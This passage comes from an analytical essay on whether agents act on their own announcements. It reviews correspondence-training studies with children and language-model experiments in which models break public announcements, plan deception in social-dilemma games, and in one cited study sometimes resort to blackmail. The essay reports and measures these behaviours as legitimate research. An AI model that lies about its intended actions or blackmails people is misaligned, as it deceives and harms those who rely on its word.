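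Assigned messages can understate an effect too. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied models' written reasoning in scenarios where the models sometimes resorted to blackmail. They inserted sentences into the reasoning, such as ones that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns. Sentences they wrote themselves or took from other models or contexts changed the blackmail rate very little. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself produced at that point had larger effects, and some kinds eliminated blackmail.

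Their method suggests a better version of the test for language models. The experimenter gives a model the same text many times, lets it write its own message each time, and compares the actions that follow different messages. If the text before the message is identical and contains everything the model can use, chance alone determines which message it writes, as in a randomised trial, even though the model writes every message itself. If the model reasons privately before writing the message, the experimenter would also have to hold that reasoning fixed, because reasoning that varies between runs could affect both the message and the action. The test is impractical if the model almost always writes the same message.

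Lowe and colleagues warn that an agent may fail in the no-message condition even if its messages contained no useful information, because neural networks are sensitive to unusual inputs, such as messages set to zero. One remedy is to compare two assigned messages. In the example, the robot goes left 86% of the time after "left" and 74% after "right", so the message's content makes a difference of 12 percentage points. But this comparison cannot show whether both messages influence the robot or only one does. Another remedy is to use a neutral message of the same form, such as "ready", as the baseline.

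A language model may also restore what the experimenter removed. Macar and colleagues found that models often repeated a deleted idea later in their reasoning. They therefore resampled the text until the idea stayed out, and counted the attempts. Without such a check, a model in the no-message condition might write "I'll go left" a few lines later and then follow that message.

Another test keeps the agent's own message and changes only whether the agent can see it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked language models questions such as which of two latitudes belonged to a city. They recorded the answer and then asked for a final one, with the first answer either visible or replaced by "xx". Because both conditions use the same questions and first answers, the model's original leaning cannot explain a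 difference between them. The models kept their first answer more often when they could see it, but not when the prompt attributed it to another model. The same design would work for announcements of actions, although this study tested only answers to factual questions.

Measuring the effect of a message requires knowing what the agent would have done without it, not only how often the agent breaks its word. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, assigned public announcements to language models so that every model faced the same choices, and the models acted against their announcements in 56.6% of cases. But if there are two actions and the experimenter assigns announcements of each equally often, an agent that ignores its announcements will break half of them.

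### Comparing the plan, the message and the action

Another approach is to record what the agent means to do before it speaks. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi and colleagues had language models write a private plan, then make a public announcement, and then choose an action. With three doors, and a plan to go left, five patterns are possible:

| Plan | Message | Action | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
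| Left | "Left" | Left | All three agree |
| Left | "Left" | Right | The agent announced its plan, then dropped it |
| Left | "Right" | Right | The message departed from the plan and the action followed the message |
| Left | "Right" | Left | The agent carried out its plan despite the message |
| Left | "Right" | Middle | The action followed neither |

The third row indicates conforming, because the message differs from the plan and the action matches the message. Shi and colleagues, who were studying deception, describe this pattern as planning to lie but then following the announcement. When the plan, message and action all agree, the agent may have reported its plan, or it may have been about to change its mind but kept to its message. So the number of trips in the third row doesn't show how much an agent conforms overall.

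The pattern in the third row can also arise by accident. With only two doors, an agent that planned to go left but said "right" will match its message whenever it drops its plan. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the robot plans to go left on 200 trips. It says "left" on 100 of them and goes right on 10 of those. It says "right" on the other 100 and goes right on 25 of those. All 25 trips fit the conforming pattern, but the robot drops its plan 10% of the time even when its message matches the plan, so only the extra 15 percentage points could be an effect of saying "right". With three doors, you can also check whether a robot that drops its plan goes to the door it named more often than to the remaining one.

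Even those 15 points may not come from the robot conforming to its message. The robot might have said "right" on trips when it was already less sure about going left. To rule this out, the experimenter can record the plan and then assign a message at random. Nothing else should change between the plan and the action. In Shi and colleagues' games, each agent saw the other players' announcements before it acted, so it might have changed its action in response to those.

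A language model's plan is also text it has written, and the model may act to match it. Shi and colleagues showed each model both its plan and its announcement again when it chose its action, so a model that stuck to its plan despite a different announcement might have been conforming to the plan. They also caution that the written plan may not reflect the process that produces the action.

An experimenter can avoid part of this problem by asking for the plan in a separate copy of the conversation and then discarding that copy, so that the model that goes on to speak and act never sees the plan. Kumaran and colleagues similarly measured a model's confidence in its first answer and then hid the answer from it. A copy may pick a different plan by chance, so recording the probability it gives to each action is better than recording a single choice. Comparing runs with and without a planning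 stage would show whether writing a plan changes what the agent does.

### Changing what the agent learns after it speaks

Reporting and conforming lead to different actions when the agent learns, after sending its message, that another action is now better. An experimenter can create this situation by revealing new facts at random after the message, such as a crowd behind one of the doors, and can vary how much the agent would lose by doing what it said.

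Suppose the robot says "left" and then learns that going left is worth less than going right. The experimenter runs some trips with its message visible and others with it hidden. In this table, also with invented numbers, the loss is in units of task reward:

| Loss from going left | Goes left, message hidden | Goes left, message visible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 89% |
| 2 | 20% | 67% |
| 4 | 6% | 33% |
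| 6 | 1% | 11% |

The robot chooses each door equally often when the doors are equally good and its message is hidden, but when it can see the message, this happens when the left door is worth about 3 units less than the right. Seeing the message therefore affects its choice as much as adding about 3 units to the value of going left. If the robot had learned to maximise task reward plus a bonus λ for matching its message, this shift would be an estimate of λ. A robot whose messages only report what it already plans to do would show no shift.

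Kumaran and colleagues varied new information in a similar way. After the model's first answer, they gave it advice supposedly from another model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, contradicted it, or was blanked out. When they hid both the advice and the first answer, any changes in the answer came from chance and small differences in wording, so this condition was a baseline for the others.

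An agent may keep to its message despite a loss for reasons other than having sent it. It may be slow to change any decision, announced or not. The experimenter can check this by having the agent make the same decision without announcing it, and then revealing the same facts. An agent may also treat its earlier message as evidence. If the robot said "left" after looking down a corridor it can no longer see, its message is a record of what it saw, which it may be sensible to trust. Keeping the original information in view until the agent acts makes this explanation less likely. Kumaran and colleagues did something similar with invented cities whose latitudes were all listed in the prompt, and the models still favoured answers they could see they had given.

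## Experiments that rewarded children for matching words and deeds

Starting in the 1960s, long before anyone tried it with neural networks, psychologists gave preschool children praise, snacks or small toys when their words matched their actions. They called this correspondence training. They hoped that rewarding what children said in class would change what the children did at home or elsewhere, where no experimenter could reward them. Alicia Bevill-Davis, Tom Clees and David Gast review 33 of these experiments, some of them with older children and adults, in the Journal of Early and Intensive Behavior Intervention (2004).

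### The procedure

The experimenter chooses something the child rarely does, such as playing with blocks, and records how often the child does it before any training. Training usually has two stages. In the first, the child earns a reward for saying the right thing, whether or not it is true. In the second, the child earns the reward only if words and deeds match.

The child's statement can come before or after the action. In say-do training, the child says "I'll play with the blocks", then plays freely, and gets a reward afterwards if they played with the blocks. *Generalization of Say-Do Correspondence* (Luciano, Herruzo and Barnes-Holmes, 2001) describes a typical trial. The experimenter asks whether the child is going to play with the doll or the ball, and may repeat the answer. After play, the experimenter hands over a token or explains that there is no token because the child did not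 do what they said. In do-say training, the child plays first and then answers a question about what they played with.

In say-do training, a child who has promised to play with the blocks can fix a mismatch only by changing the play. In do-say training, the child has already played, so only the child's account can change that day. The child can still play differently the next day, which is why Bevill-Davis and colleagues regard do-say training as similar to say-do training with a longer gap before the next chance to act.

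### One reward, two responses

Risley and Hart (1968), in *Developing correspondence between the non-verbal and verbal behavior of preschool children*, used the do-say order with seven boys and five girls aged four and five from poor families, in two groups of six. They selected materials that the children seldom used in free play, such as blocks and paints. After play, when the children sat together, an adult asked what they had played with. The researchers recorded the percentage of children who said they had used the selected material and the percentage who had actually used it.

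At first, any child who claimed to have used the material got a snack at the end of the day. Claims went up, but play hardly changed. Risley and Hart then gave the snack only for true claims. In one group, the children began to play with the material, so their play came to match their claims. In the other group, the same rule at first led the children to make fewer claims, until their claims matched how little they used the material.

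This reward is not quite a match bonus, because an honest "I didn't play with the blocks" earned nothing:

| What the child did and said | Snack for any claim | Snack for true claims | Match bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Played with blocks, said so | Yes | Yes | λ |
| Didn't play with blocks, said they had | Yes | No | 0 |
| Played with blocks, didn't say so | No | No | 0 |
| Didn't play with blocks, didn't say they had | No | No | λ |

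False claims no longer earned a snack, so children who stopped making them gained nothing. Under a match bonus, they would have earned λ every day without touching the blocks, so a match bonus gives children even more reason to change their words.

As with the learning agents described earlier, the outcome may have depended on whether the children's claims or their play changed faster. Suppose the snack is worth 1 to a child and giving up a favourite toy for the blocks is a loss of 0.5. If the child still claims to have used the blocks on 90% of days, whatever really happened, playing with them brings an expected 0.9 in snacks, which is more than the loss. If the child has already lost the habit of saying so and makes the claim on only 30% of days, playing with them brings an expected 0.3, which is less than the loss. This explanation is only a guess. The children in each group could also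 hear one another's answers and copy one another's play, so the contrast between the groups is closer to a comparison of two cases than of twelve.

Over the whole study, the training increased play with the chosen materials. After Risley and Hart repeated it with several materials, rewarding any claim to have played with a new one, true or false, was enough to get the children to play with it. They concluded that the children had acquired a general tendency to match words and deeds.

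The children may instead have thought the snack still depended on what they did. Two later experiments reviewed by Bevill-Davis and colleagues fit this idea. In one, R. A. Baer, Williams and colleagues (1984) trained four children in the say-do order, then rewarded them for their promises alone but held the reward back until after play. The children played with three new toys as promised, perhaps because the delay kept them from noticing that the reward no longer depended on play. In the other, the same researchers (1985) rewarded a four-year-old girl only for what she said. She kept doing what she said for 12 days, then stopped completely, and started again as soon as the reward depended on her actions matching her words.

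### Whether saying or doing comes first

Israel and O'Leary (1973), in *Developing Correspondence between Children's Words and Deeds*, directly compared the say-do and do-say orders. They trained two groups of four-year-olds, 16 children in all, from Head Start, the US preschool programme for low-income families. They measured the percentage of children whose words and play matched. Rewarding words alone again failed to change play. When the reward required both words and play, the say-do order produced more matching. The do-say order produced a lot of matching only in children who had already had say-do training. A second experiment left out part of the training and gave the same result.

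The difference fits the limits on repair described above. In the say-do order, the experimenter had the child name a toy that children rarely chose, and the child could earn the reward only by then playing with it. In effect, the experimenter chose the child's words and rewarded the child for changing their play to match. These promises were therefore not reports of what the child already intended.

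But order may not have been the only difference. In some say-do experiments, the experimenter put a snack in the child's cup as soon as the child made the promise, and the child could eat it only after keeping the promise, so the waiting snack was a reminder. Bevill-Davis and colleagues make this point about two other studies, and their table puts Israel and O'Leary's in the same category. They also describe Paniagua and Baer (1982), who tried rewarding eight preschoolers at different points between the promise and the child's later account of what they had done. Setting a toy aside at the promise and giving it to the child only if they followed through worked better than rewarding true accounts afterwards, and rewarding promises alone worked worst. Paniagua and Baer suggested that the number of points with a reward might matter more than whether saying or doing came first.

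It is also unclear whether training in one order carries over to the other. Israel (1973) found no carryover in six Head Start children who went from do-say to say-do. Wilson, Rusch and Lee (1992) did find it in four 13-year-old boys with moderate intellectual disabilities and severe language delays. Before each workout at a recreation centre, the boys named four exercise machines they planned to use, and afterwards they named the four they had used. Only accurate reports of what they had used earned praise, but their plans became more accurate too.

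Unlike the children in most of these studies, the boys decided for themselves what to say, so their plans could have become more accurate through conforming, reporting or both. The boys might also have thought the praise at the end was partly for keeping to their plans.

### True and untrue reports of sharing

Sharing a toy or praising another child is more useful than playing with blocks, and easier to lie about. Rogers-Warren and Baer (1976), in *Correspondence between saying and doing*, studied 32 four-year-olds in five small groups at a university preschool. Adults demonstrated sharing and praising, then rewarded the children for saying that they had done the same.

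The experiments used a multiple-baseline design, which starts the training for each behaviour at a different time. If sharing increases when the training for sharing starts, while praising stays flat until the training for praising starts, something like a change of mood in the classroom is an unlikely cause.

In the first experiment, rewarding the children for any report, true or untrue, quickly increased their reports of sharing but not their actual sharing. When only true reports earned the reward, both the reports and the sharing increased, and the same happened with praising. The adults demonstrated the behaviours in both stages, so the demonstrations alone can't explain why sharing increased only in the second.

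The second experiment left out the stage in which untrue reports were rewarded, and sharing and praising still increased. Israel and Brown (1977) confirmed this with 16 Head Start children, half of whom skipped that stage and did just as well as the rest. They proposed using the stage as a control, since it shows that talk alone does not change behaviour. *The Effects of Do-Say and Phase Sequencing on Correspondence Behaviors* (McManus, 1984), a thesis on seven preschoolers, found less clear results about the order of the stages, but rewarding words alone again mostly produced more words.

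Children also misreport their actions when a reward gives them a reason to. In an experiment by deFreitas Ribeiro (1989), eight children played with up to three toys out of six and then said which they had used. They were accurate when no reward depended on their answers. When saying "yes" earned a reward, two of them began to say they had used all six toys, and five did so in a group setting. When accurate answers were rewarded, the children's reports again matched their play almost completely.

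### What counts as correspondence

Israel (1978), in *Some thoughts on correspondence between saying and doing*, criticised the concepts and methods of this research, including its loose definitions. The experiments above, for example, use "correspondence" both for keeping a promise and for truthfully reporting something already done, although a child who is good at one may be poor at the other. A child who says nothing about the blocks and doesn't play with them may count as showing correspondence or not, depending on the study. Karlan and Rusch (1982), in another paper called *Correspondence between saying and doing*, added the term "noncorrespondence" and related the definitions to whether the training was meant to increase or suppress a behaviour.

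Matthews, Shimoff and Catania (1987), in *Saying and Doing*, went further. They argued that you can't tell whether a child's words and deeds correspond by looking only at occasions when the child says something. You also have to know what the child does on the other occasions. Take three invented children, each watched on 20 days:

| | Plays with blocks after saying so | Plays with blocks without saying so |
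|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 days of 10 | 9 days of 10 |
| Ben | 9 days of 10 | 1 day of 10 |
| Cal | 1 day of 10 | 9 days of 10 |

Ana and Ben keep their word equally often, but Ana likes blocks and plays with them whether or not she said she would. Only Ben shows positive correspondence as Matthews and colleagues define it, where doing is likely after saying and unlikely otherwise. Cal shows the reverse, a negative correspondence. Most training experiments prompted the child to name the toy every time, so they had no training days on which the child said nothing.

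Stokes, Osnes and Guevremont (1987), in a commentary also called *Saying and doing*, replied that this was more complicated than applied work needed, since the main issue was whether people do what they say. In *Correspondence Between Definitions and Procedures*, Catania, Shimoff and Matthews (1987) answered that the two definitions were close, but that Stokes and colleagues' definition depended on a particular experimental procedure and might have to change if the procedure changed.

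Matthews and colleagues are right about Ana, but their definition does not settle whether Ben is conforming or reporting. Finding out would take something like the assigned-message test, with someone else deciding which days he speaks.

### Leaving out the child's statement

R. A. Baer, Detrich and Weninger studied six children at a day-care centre in *On the functional role of the verbalization in correspondence training procedures* (1988). They kept the adult's prompt before play and the reward after it, and varied only whether the child made a statement in between. The statement made no difference to how much the children played with the target toy. In a second experiment they also tried leaving out the adult's prompt. The children played with the toy much less when nobody mentioned it beforehand, but when the adult spoke, it again didn't clearly matter whether the child did.

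These children may therefore have been responding to the adult's words rather than conforming to their own. The prompt told them which toy would earn the reward, and they could act on that without promising anything. The researchers concluded that there was reason to doubt the usual view of correspondence training as a way to teach self-control. The result does not rule that view out, since a child who says nothing aloud may still be repeating the plan silently. In a later review, R. A. Baer (1990) wrote that experiments like this had neither proved nor disproved that children's words guided their actions.

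Deacon and Konarski (1987) had reached a similar result with twelve adults with moderate intellectual disabilities. Six went through say-do training. The other six made no statements, but were rewarded for the target behaviour and told why they had or hadn't earned the reward. Four people in each group improved, and both groups kept up the behaviour for two months. Deacon and Konarski thought the participants had learned a rule about what earned the reward, and that it didn't matter whether they learned it from their own promise or from the explanation.

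The best evidence that children's own words affect their behavior comes from Ward and Stare (1990). Six of their twelve children promised to play with a toy, and the other six were told to play with it. Both groups played with it about equally, but only the children who had made promises later kept their word about an activity that was not part of the training. In their review, Bevill-Davis and colleagues classify this as a limited demonstration.

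Luciano and colleagues trained eleven preschoolers to say which of three figures they would touch in another room. Some of the children then kept saying their choice aloud, while others switched to indicating it with symbols on paper. Afterwards, the children who used symbols were more likely to do what they said in new tasks. The researchers attributed this to the symbols carrying cues from the room where the children made the plan into the room where they acted on it.

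### Small groups and easy choices

Most of these experiments follow a few children closely as the reward rules change. This design is good for testing whether a reward changes those children's behaviour. Across many small groups, the main result has been that rewarding children for what they say mostly affects what they say, while rewarding them for matching their words and deeds usually changes what they do as well. Bevill-Davis and colleagues warn that such small samples provide little evidence about how far the results apply to anyone else.

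Small samples also cannot reliably show that two methods are equally good. Deacon and Konarski's experiment had six people in each group, so a standard significance test would detect a difference only if at least five more people improved in one group than in the other. The experiment could easily have missed a real benefit from making promises. The 1988 experiment is stronger on this point because it compared each child with and without the statement, but it still involved only six children.

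The settings also limit the conclusions. The children were mostly choosing between toys a few minutes after speaking, with an adult nearby, and nothing had happened in the meantime to make their promise a bad idea. By keeping it, they gave up little more than time with a toy they liked better. Olsen-Woods, Miltenberger and Foreman (1998) tried the method where more was at stake, teaching 31 Head Start children to get away from a stranger who tried to lure them. Adding say-do training to ordinary safety lessons made no significant difference, and children who moved away quickly in role play often failed to do so when a stranger approached them in the community.

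Lloyd (2002) reported in *A review of correspondence training* that researchers had almost abandoned the subject after 1992. A few have since trained children to deliberately do something other than what they said they would do. In *Using Arbitrary Stimuli to Teach Say-Do Correspondence to Children with Autism*, DiCola and Clayton (2017) used cards with simple shapes to tell five children whether the next reward would be for doing what they had said or for doing something else. Two of the children never got past learning which cards belonged together, and the results for the group as a whole were mixed.

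## What language-model agents do after announcing an action

The children in correspondence training earned snacks and toys for matching their words and deeds. No study in this section rewards its models for doing so, and the companies that built the models have not described training them with a bonus for keeping announcements. The results therefore show how the models behave before a bonus for matching is added. In the corridor example, the robot's behaviour before the bonus helped determine whether it changed its messages to match its actions or its actions to match its messages.

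### Announcements assigned by the experimenters

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi and colleagues tested nine models in six games. Three of the games offer two options:

- In the Diner's Dilemma, players order a cheap or an expensive dish and split the bill equally.
- In the El Farol Bar game, players go to a bar or stay at home, and going pays only if fewer than half of them go.
- In the Volunteer's Dilemma, everyone loses heavily unless at least one player volunteers.

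In the other three, each player picks a number from 0 to 5:

- In the Tragedy of the Commons, it is the number of fish to take from a lake that collapses if the group takes too many.
- In Public Goods, it is the number of tokens to give to a shared pool.
- In Weakest Link, it is the effort to put into a project whose reward depends on whoever works least.

The prompt included the action the model had "publicly announced" and the other players' announcements, and instructed the model to maximise its own outcome. The model then chose its real action. The researchers asked each question five times and used the most common answer.

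The models broke 56.6% of these announcements on average, ranging from 29% for Qwen3-30B to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash. The experiment had no condition in which the models announced nothing, so the 43% that they kept can't be attributed to the message.

The design does allow a weaker comparison. The experimenters combined every possible announcement by the model with every situation it could face. A model that took no notice of its own announcement would therefore break half of them in the two-option games and five sixths of them in the six-option games. Averaged over the six games, that is 66.7%, which is exactly the figure for GPT-5-mini. Other models differed from it a good deal, as these results for groups of five players show:

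| Announcements broken | Volunteer | Diner's | El Farol | Commons | Public Goods | Weakest Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected if ignored | 50% | 50% | 50% | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| GPT-5-mini | 50% | 50% | 50% | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 40% | 90% | 57% | 48% | 50% |
| Qwen3-235B | 20% | 60% | 90% | 56% | 83% | 47% |
| Qwen3-30B | 10% | 20% | 80% | 38% | 0% | 3% |

A figure lower than the one in the first row suggests that the announcement made the model more likely to take the named action, and a higher figure suggests that it made the model less likely to. Qwen3-30B always did what it had announced in Public Goods, although giving nothing always earns a player more. In El Farol, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the opposite of what it had supposedly announced in 9 of 10 scenarios with five players, and in all 14 scenarios with three or four. About half of these reversals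 would have lowered its payoff if the other players had done what they announced. This is the same negative correspondence as that of Cal, the invented child who played with blocks mainly when he hadn't said he would. Claude may have predicted that the others would plan around its announcement, but this is a guess. Each figure for the two-option games comes from only ten scenarios, so small differences mean little.

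Averaged over all nine models, the breaking rate was 10 percentage points below the 66.7% expected from models that ignore their announcements. So the content of the announcement affected what some models did, and on balance made them more likely to do what they had announced. This may be mostly because a model can choose a number simply because it appears in the prompt, whoever announced it, rather than because the model is keeping a promise. A control that attributed the same number to another player would show how much of the effect this explains.

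The researchers also had GPT-5.1 read the models' explanations for 20,428 choices that broke their announcements. About half of the explanations did not mention the announcement. The share ranged from 19% for Qwen3-235B to 83% for GPT-5-mini, which fits the evidence that GPT-5-mini also ignored its announcements when choosing. In about one in six explanations, the model called its choice something like a lie or a broken promise, or reasoned strategically about announcements. Shi and colleagues conclude that most of this promise-breaking looks like unreflective pursuit of payoff. But the prompt asked only for brief reasoning, so a model could have weighed its announcement without mentioning it.

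### Announcements the models wrote themselves

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi and colleagues let the models choose what to announce. Five copies of the same model played one of the six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, the agents made announcements in turn, and then all chose their actions. Afterwards they saw the results and rated how much they trusted one another, and each agent received its own ratings before the next round. Twenty repetitions gave 1,000 announcements per model per game.

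The table gives the share of announcements that the agents broke. The figure in brackets is the share that they broke after already planning to announce one thing and do another:

| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 97% (97%) | 27% (26%) | 98% (98%) |
| El Farol Bar | 49% (16%) | 37% (27%) | 99% (99%) |
| Tragedy of the Commons | 74% (40%) | 54% (48%) | 10% (3%) |
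| Volunteer's Dilemma | 29% (1%) | 62% (28%) | 66% (57%) |
| Public Goods | 26% (24%) | 20% (18%) | 88% (83%) |
| Weakest Link | 15% (12%) | 0% (0%) | 25% (19%) |

Across all games and models, the agents broke 49% of their announcements, and 79% of those breaches were already in the agents' plans. No model was consistently honest or dishonest. Claude kept every announcement in Weakest Link, where it always put in full effort. Because its plan, message and action never varied, this result doesn't show whether announcing had any effect.

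Two models can also break their announcements at high rates while doing opposite things. In the Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 announced "cheap" and ordered the expensive dish, while Llama announced "expensive" and ordered the cheap one. A match bonus would affect the two models differently. The expensive dish is worth 5 more to the diner and adds 6 to the bill, of which the diner pays 1.2, for a net gain of 3.8. A bonus below 3.8 would not make GPT-5.2 order the cheap dish it announced, and it could collect the bonus more easily by announcing "expensive". Llama could gain both the 3.8 and the bonus by ordering the expensive dish it already announces. If all five Llama agents did this, each agent's payoff would fall from 3 to 2. These are predictions from the payoff rule, since nobody has run the training.

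### Plans to deviate that the agents did not carry out

Agents rarely planned one action, announced another, and then did what they announced, which is the pattern that would indicate conforming. This happened in 4% of cases over all games and models. It was most frequent for Claude in El Farol, at 22%, followed by GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma, at 18%. In eight of the 18 combinations of model and game, the rate was 1% or less.

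An agent that drops its plan in a two-option game matches a contrary announcement automatically, so these figures need a comparison. The appendix gives enough detail to work out how often agents dropped their plans after announcing them truthfully, and how often they did so after announcing the opposite:

| | Dropped a plan it had announced | Dropped a plan after announcing the opposite |
|---|---|---|
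| GPT-5.2, El Farol | 42% | 24% |
| GPT-5.2, Volunteer | 35% | 93% |
| Claude, El Farol | 19% | 45% |
| Claude, Volunteer | 48% | 4% |
| Llama, Volunteer | 20% | 2% |

The right-hand figure is higher in only two of the five rows, so announcing an action did not generally make agents more likely to take it. In the other three, agents stuck to their plans more firmly when they had announced the opposite, perhaps because a plan that already includes a false announcement is more settled.

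Even the 93% for GPT-5.2 has a plausible explanation other than conforming. The agents made their announcements in turn, and each saw the earlier ones before making its own. An agent that had planned not to volunteer might see that nobody else was volunteering either, decide to volunteer, say so, and do it. Its message would then report its new intention, while its written plan still recorded the old one. Counting only the first speakers would test this, because they saw no announcements between writing a plan and making their own. Announcements made after an agent's own could also have changed its decision before it acted.

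The Diner's Dilemma largely avoids this problem because the expensive dish gives a player a higher payoff whatever the others order. In that game, the three models announced something other than their plan 2,214 times and followed the announcement instead of the plan in only 4 of those cases. This is the study's clearest sign that the models did not change their actions to match announcements that conflicted with their plans.

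However, the agents could still see their written plans when they acted, so they may have been matching what they had written rather than acting on the plans themselves. The planning prompt also asked separately what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have suggested to the models that the two could differ.

### Which side changed as announcements became true

In several games, the agents' announcements became more accurate over the ten rounds. Shi and colleagues report average payoffs for each round, and in some games these show whether the agents' actions also changed.

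The Diner's Dilemma is the simplest case. A group earns an average of 2 if everyone orders the expensive dish and 3 if everyone orders the cheap one, so the average payoff is 2 plus the share of cheap orders. Claude broke all its announcements in the first round and 6% in the second. Its average payoff was 2.00 in every round except the second, when it was 2.01. It therefore ordered the expensive dish almost every time, and it broke fewer announcements because it stopped announcing "cheap".

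Public Goods takes a little more arithmetic. Each player starts with 5 tokens and gives some number of them, g, to the pool, which the game multiplies by 1.5 and shares equally. If ḡ is the average gift, the average payoff is

5 − ḡ + 1.5ḡ = 5 + 0.5ḡ

Doubling the amount by which the payoff exceeds 5 therefore gives the average gift. These gifts are inferred from the payoffs:

| Round | GPT-5.2: broken | GPT-5.2: average gift | Claude: broken | Claude: average gift |
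|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 0.24 | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 62% | 1.00 | 17% | 0 |
| 4 | 22% | 0.34 | 16% | 0.94 |
| 7 | 9% | 0.06 | 6% | 1.72 |
| 10 | 5% | 0.06 | 8% | 2.14 |

GPT-5.2 ended up both announcing and giving almost nothing. Its gifts rose briefly in the second round, but over the whole game its announcements fell until they matched its gifts.

The Claude agents' announcements became mostly true before their gifts began to rise. In the second round, no agent gave any tokens, so the 83% of announcements that were true must have been announcements of zero. Gifts then rose to an average of 2.14 tokens. Since most announcements remained true, the announced amounts must have risen too. The agents may have announced larger gifts and then given what they announced, or decided to give more and then announced it. Growing trust could also have raised both, since the average trust rating rose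 from 1.00 to 4.19 out of 5. The payoffs are consistent with all three explanations.

In the Volunteer's Dilemma, the agents' actions changed between rounds. Nobody volunteered in the first round in any of the Llama or Claude groups, so every player lost 5. Llama's agents broke 98% of their announcements in that round, which means nearly all of them had said they would volunteer. In the second round, their average payoff rose to 0.07 and their breaking rate fell to 41%, so many must have begun to volunteer as announced. But the first-round loss alone gave them enough reason to do so. Claude's agents also changed their actions, and their average payoff rose from −5.00 to −0.52, but they broke their announcements slightly more often, with the rate going from 60% to 68%.

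### Groups that mixed models

Shi and colleagues also put one or two agents of one model in groups with agents of another. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played the Diner's Dilemma together, both began by announcing "cheap" and ordering the expensive dish. By the fourth round, according to the paper, both truthfully announced "expensive" and trusted each other more. Someone who measured only whether announcements matched orders would see a large improvement, but payoffs stayed at 2.00 because the agents were still ordering the same dish.

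The averages over all ten rounds fit this account in only half of the six seating arrangements. With one Claude agent among four GPT-5.2 agents, the GPT-5.2 agents still broke 66% of their announcements when Claude spoke first and 76% when it spoke last. But payoffs stayed at 2.00 or 2.01 in every arrangement, so play hardly changed even where agents kept breaking many of their announcements.

A lone Llama agent that spoke first earned 0.82 per round among four GPT-5.2 agents, which earned 2.37 each, and 0.02 among four Claude agents, which earned 2.62 each. Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treated the others' announcements as commitments, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treated announcements as cheap talk. This explanation fits the Claude groups poorly. The payoffs there imply that the Claude agents almost always ordered the expensive dish, and they broke only 14% of their announcements, so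 they usually announced the expensive dish and then ordered it. Llama still ordered the cheap dish about half the time, although an agent that relied on those announcements would have had no reason to expect cooperation.

### General promises and apologies

Other studies look at statements less specific than "I will order the cheap dish". *Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another* (2025) presents a benchmark that pairs a question about a model's opinion or principle with a question about what it would choose in a corresponding situation. Inconsistency was widespread across models and subjects. The researchers then trained models on only one type of question and found that this affected answers to the other type weakly and unpredictably. A reward that changes what a model says therefore may not reliably change what it does, or vice versa.

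Models can also make the same promise every time, which leaves no runs with a different promise to compare. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, asked three open-weight models how they would handle a conflict between company policy and pressure to break it. A judge model rated the commitment to policy as strong or absolute in 100% of runs. The models then decided a specific case, and someone argued against their decision. Under that pressure, 2.9% of Gemma's runs, 5.5% of DeepSeek's and 6.2% of GLM's ended in a breach.

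The models complied in at least 93% of runs, but the promise may have had no effect on compliance, because the prompt already contained the rules and every run included the question about commitment. Some runs added a description of the agent as committed to rules, along with three invented memories of resisting pressure. These additions raised Gemma's compliance from 91.2% to 97.1% but made no clear difference to the other two models. All three models promised to comply just as strongly without them. Because the description and the memories always appeared together, it is unclear which of them helped Gemma.

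An apology can imply a promise to behave differently. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do worse if both defect. They told two copies of a model how the previous round had ended, let each decide whether to apologise, showed each the other's decision, and asked for the next move. The relationship between apologising and cooperating differed sharply between models:

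| Model and previous round | Cooperated after apologising | Cooperated without apologising |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, after defecting against a cooperator | 73% | 41% |
| Mistral Large 3, after both defected | 49% | 94% |

Apologising may not have caused Claude to cooperate more or Mistral to cooperate less. The models chose when to apologise, so whatever led Claude to apologise may also have led it to cooperate. To measure the effect of apologising, the experimenters would have had to assign apologies at random. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro apologised after almost every defection of their own and usually went on to cooperate, so their behaviour with and without an apology can't be compared.

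In a second experiment, the models could back up an apology by taking on some of the other player's penalty. After defecting against a cooperator, Mistral did this in all 30 trials but cooperated in only 18 of the rounds that followed. So a model may defect again even after accepting part of a penalty to back up its apology.

Some apparent mismatches between an agent's words and actions may occur because the agent is mistaken about what its words refer to. In one exchange, Claude apologised and proposed that both players "cooperate" by choosing Option A, which was the option to defect. Both then chose Option A. Claude did what it proposed, but a measure of whether agents cooperate after sending a cooperative message would count this as a failure to follow through.

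## When acting on an earlier message is a useful commitment

The language models in these experiments lost nothing under the rules when they broke an announcement. With a match bonus λ, an agent that broke its word would miss the bonus. Once the agent has sent its message, missing a bonus of λ has the same effect on its choice as a penalty of λ. (The two differ beforehand, since an agent that stays silent avoids the penalty but also misses the bonus.) Whether the bonus does any good depends on what the listener does after hearing the message, as three standard games from economics show.

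### The stag hunt

Two hunters each choose between stag and rabbits, and catching a stag takes both of them. The economist Robert Aumann used a version of this game in 1990 to argue that talk can be useless. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, give the payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| Hunts stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Hunts rabbits | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

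Let q be the chance that the partner hunts stag. Hunting stag then earns 9q on average, and hunting rabbits earns 8q + 7(1 − q), or 7 + q. A hunter that has announced "stag" also gets λ for hunting it, so it keeps its word when

λ > 7 − 8q

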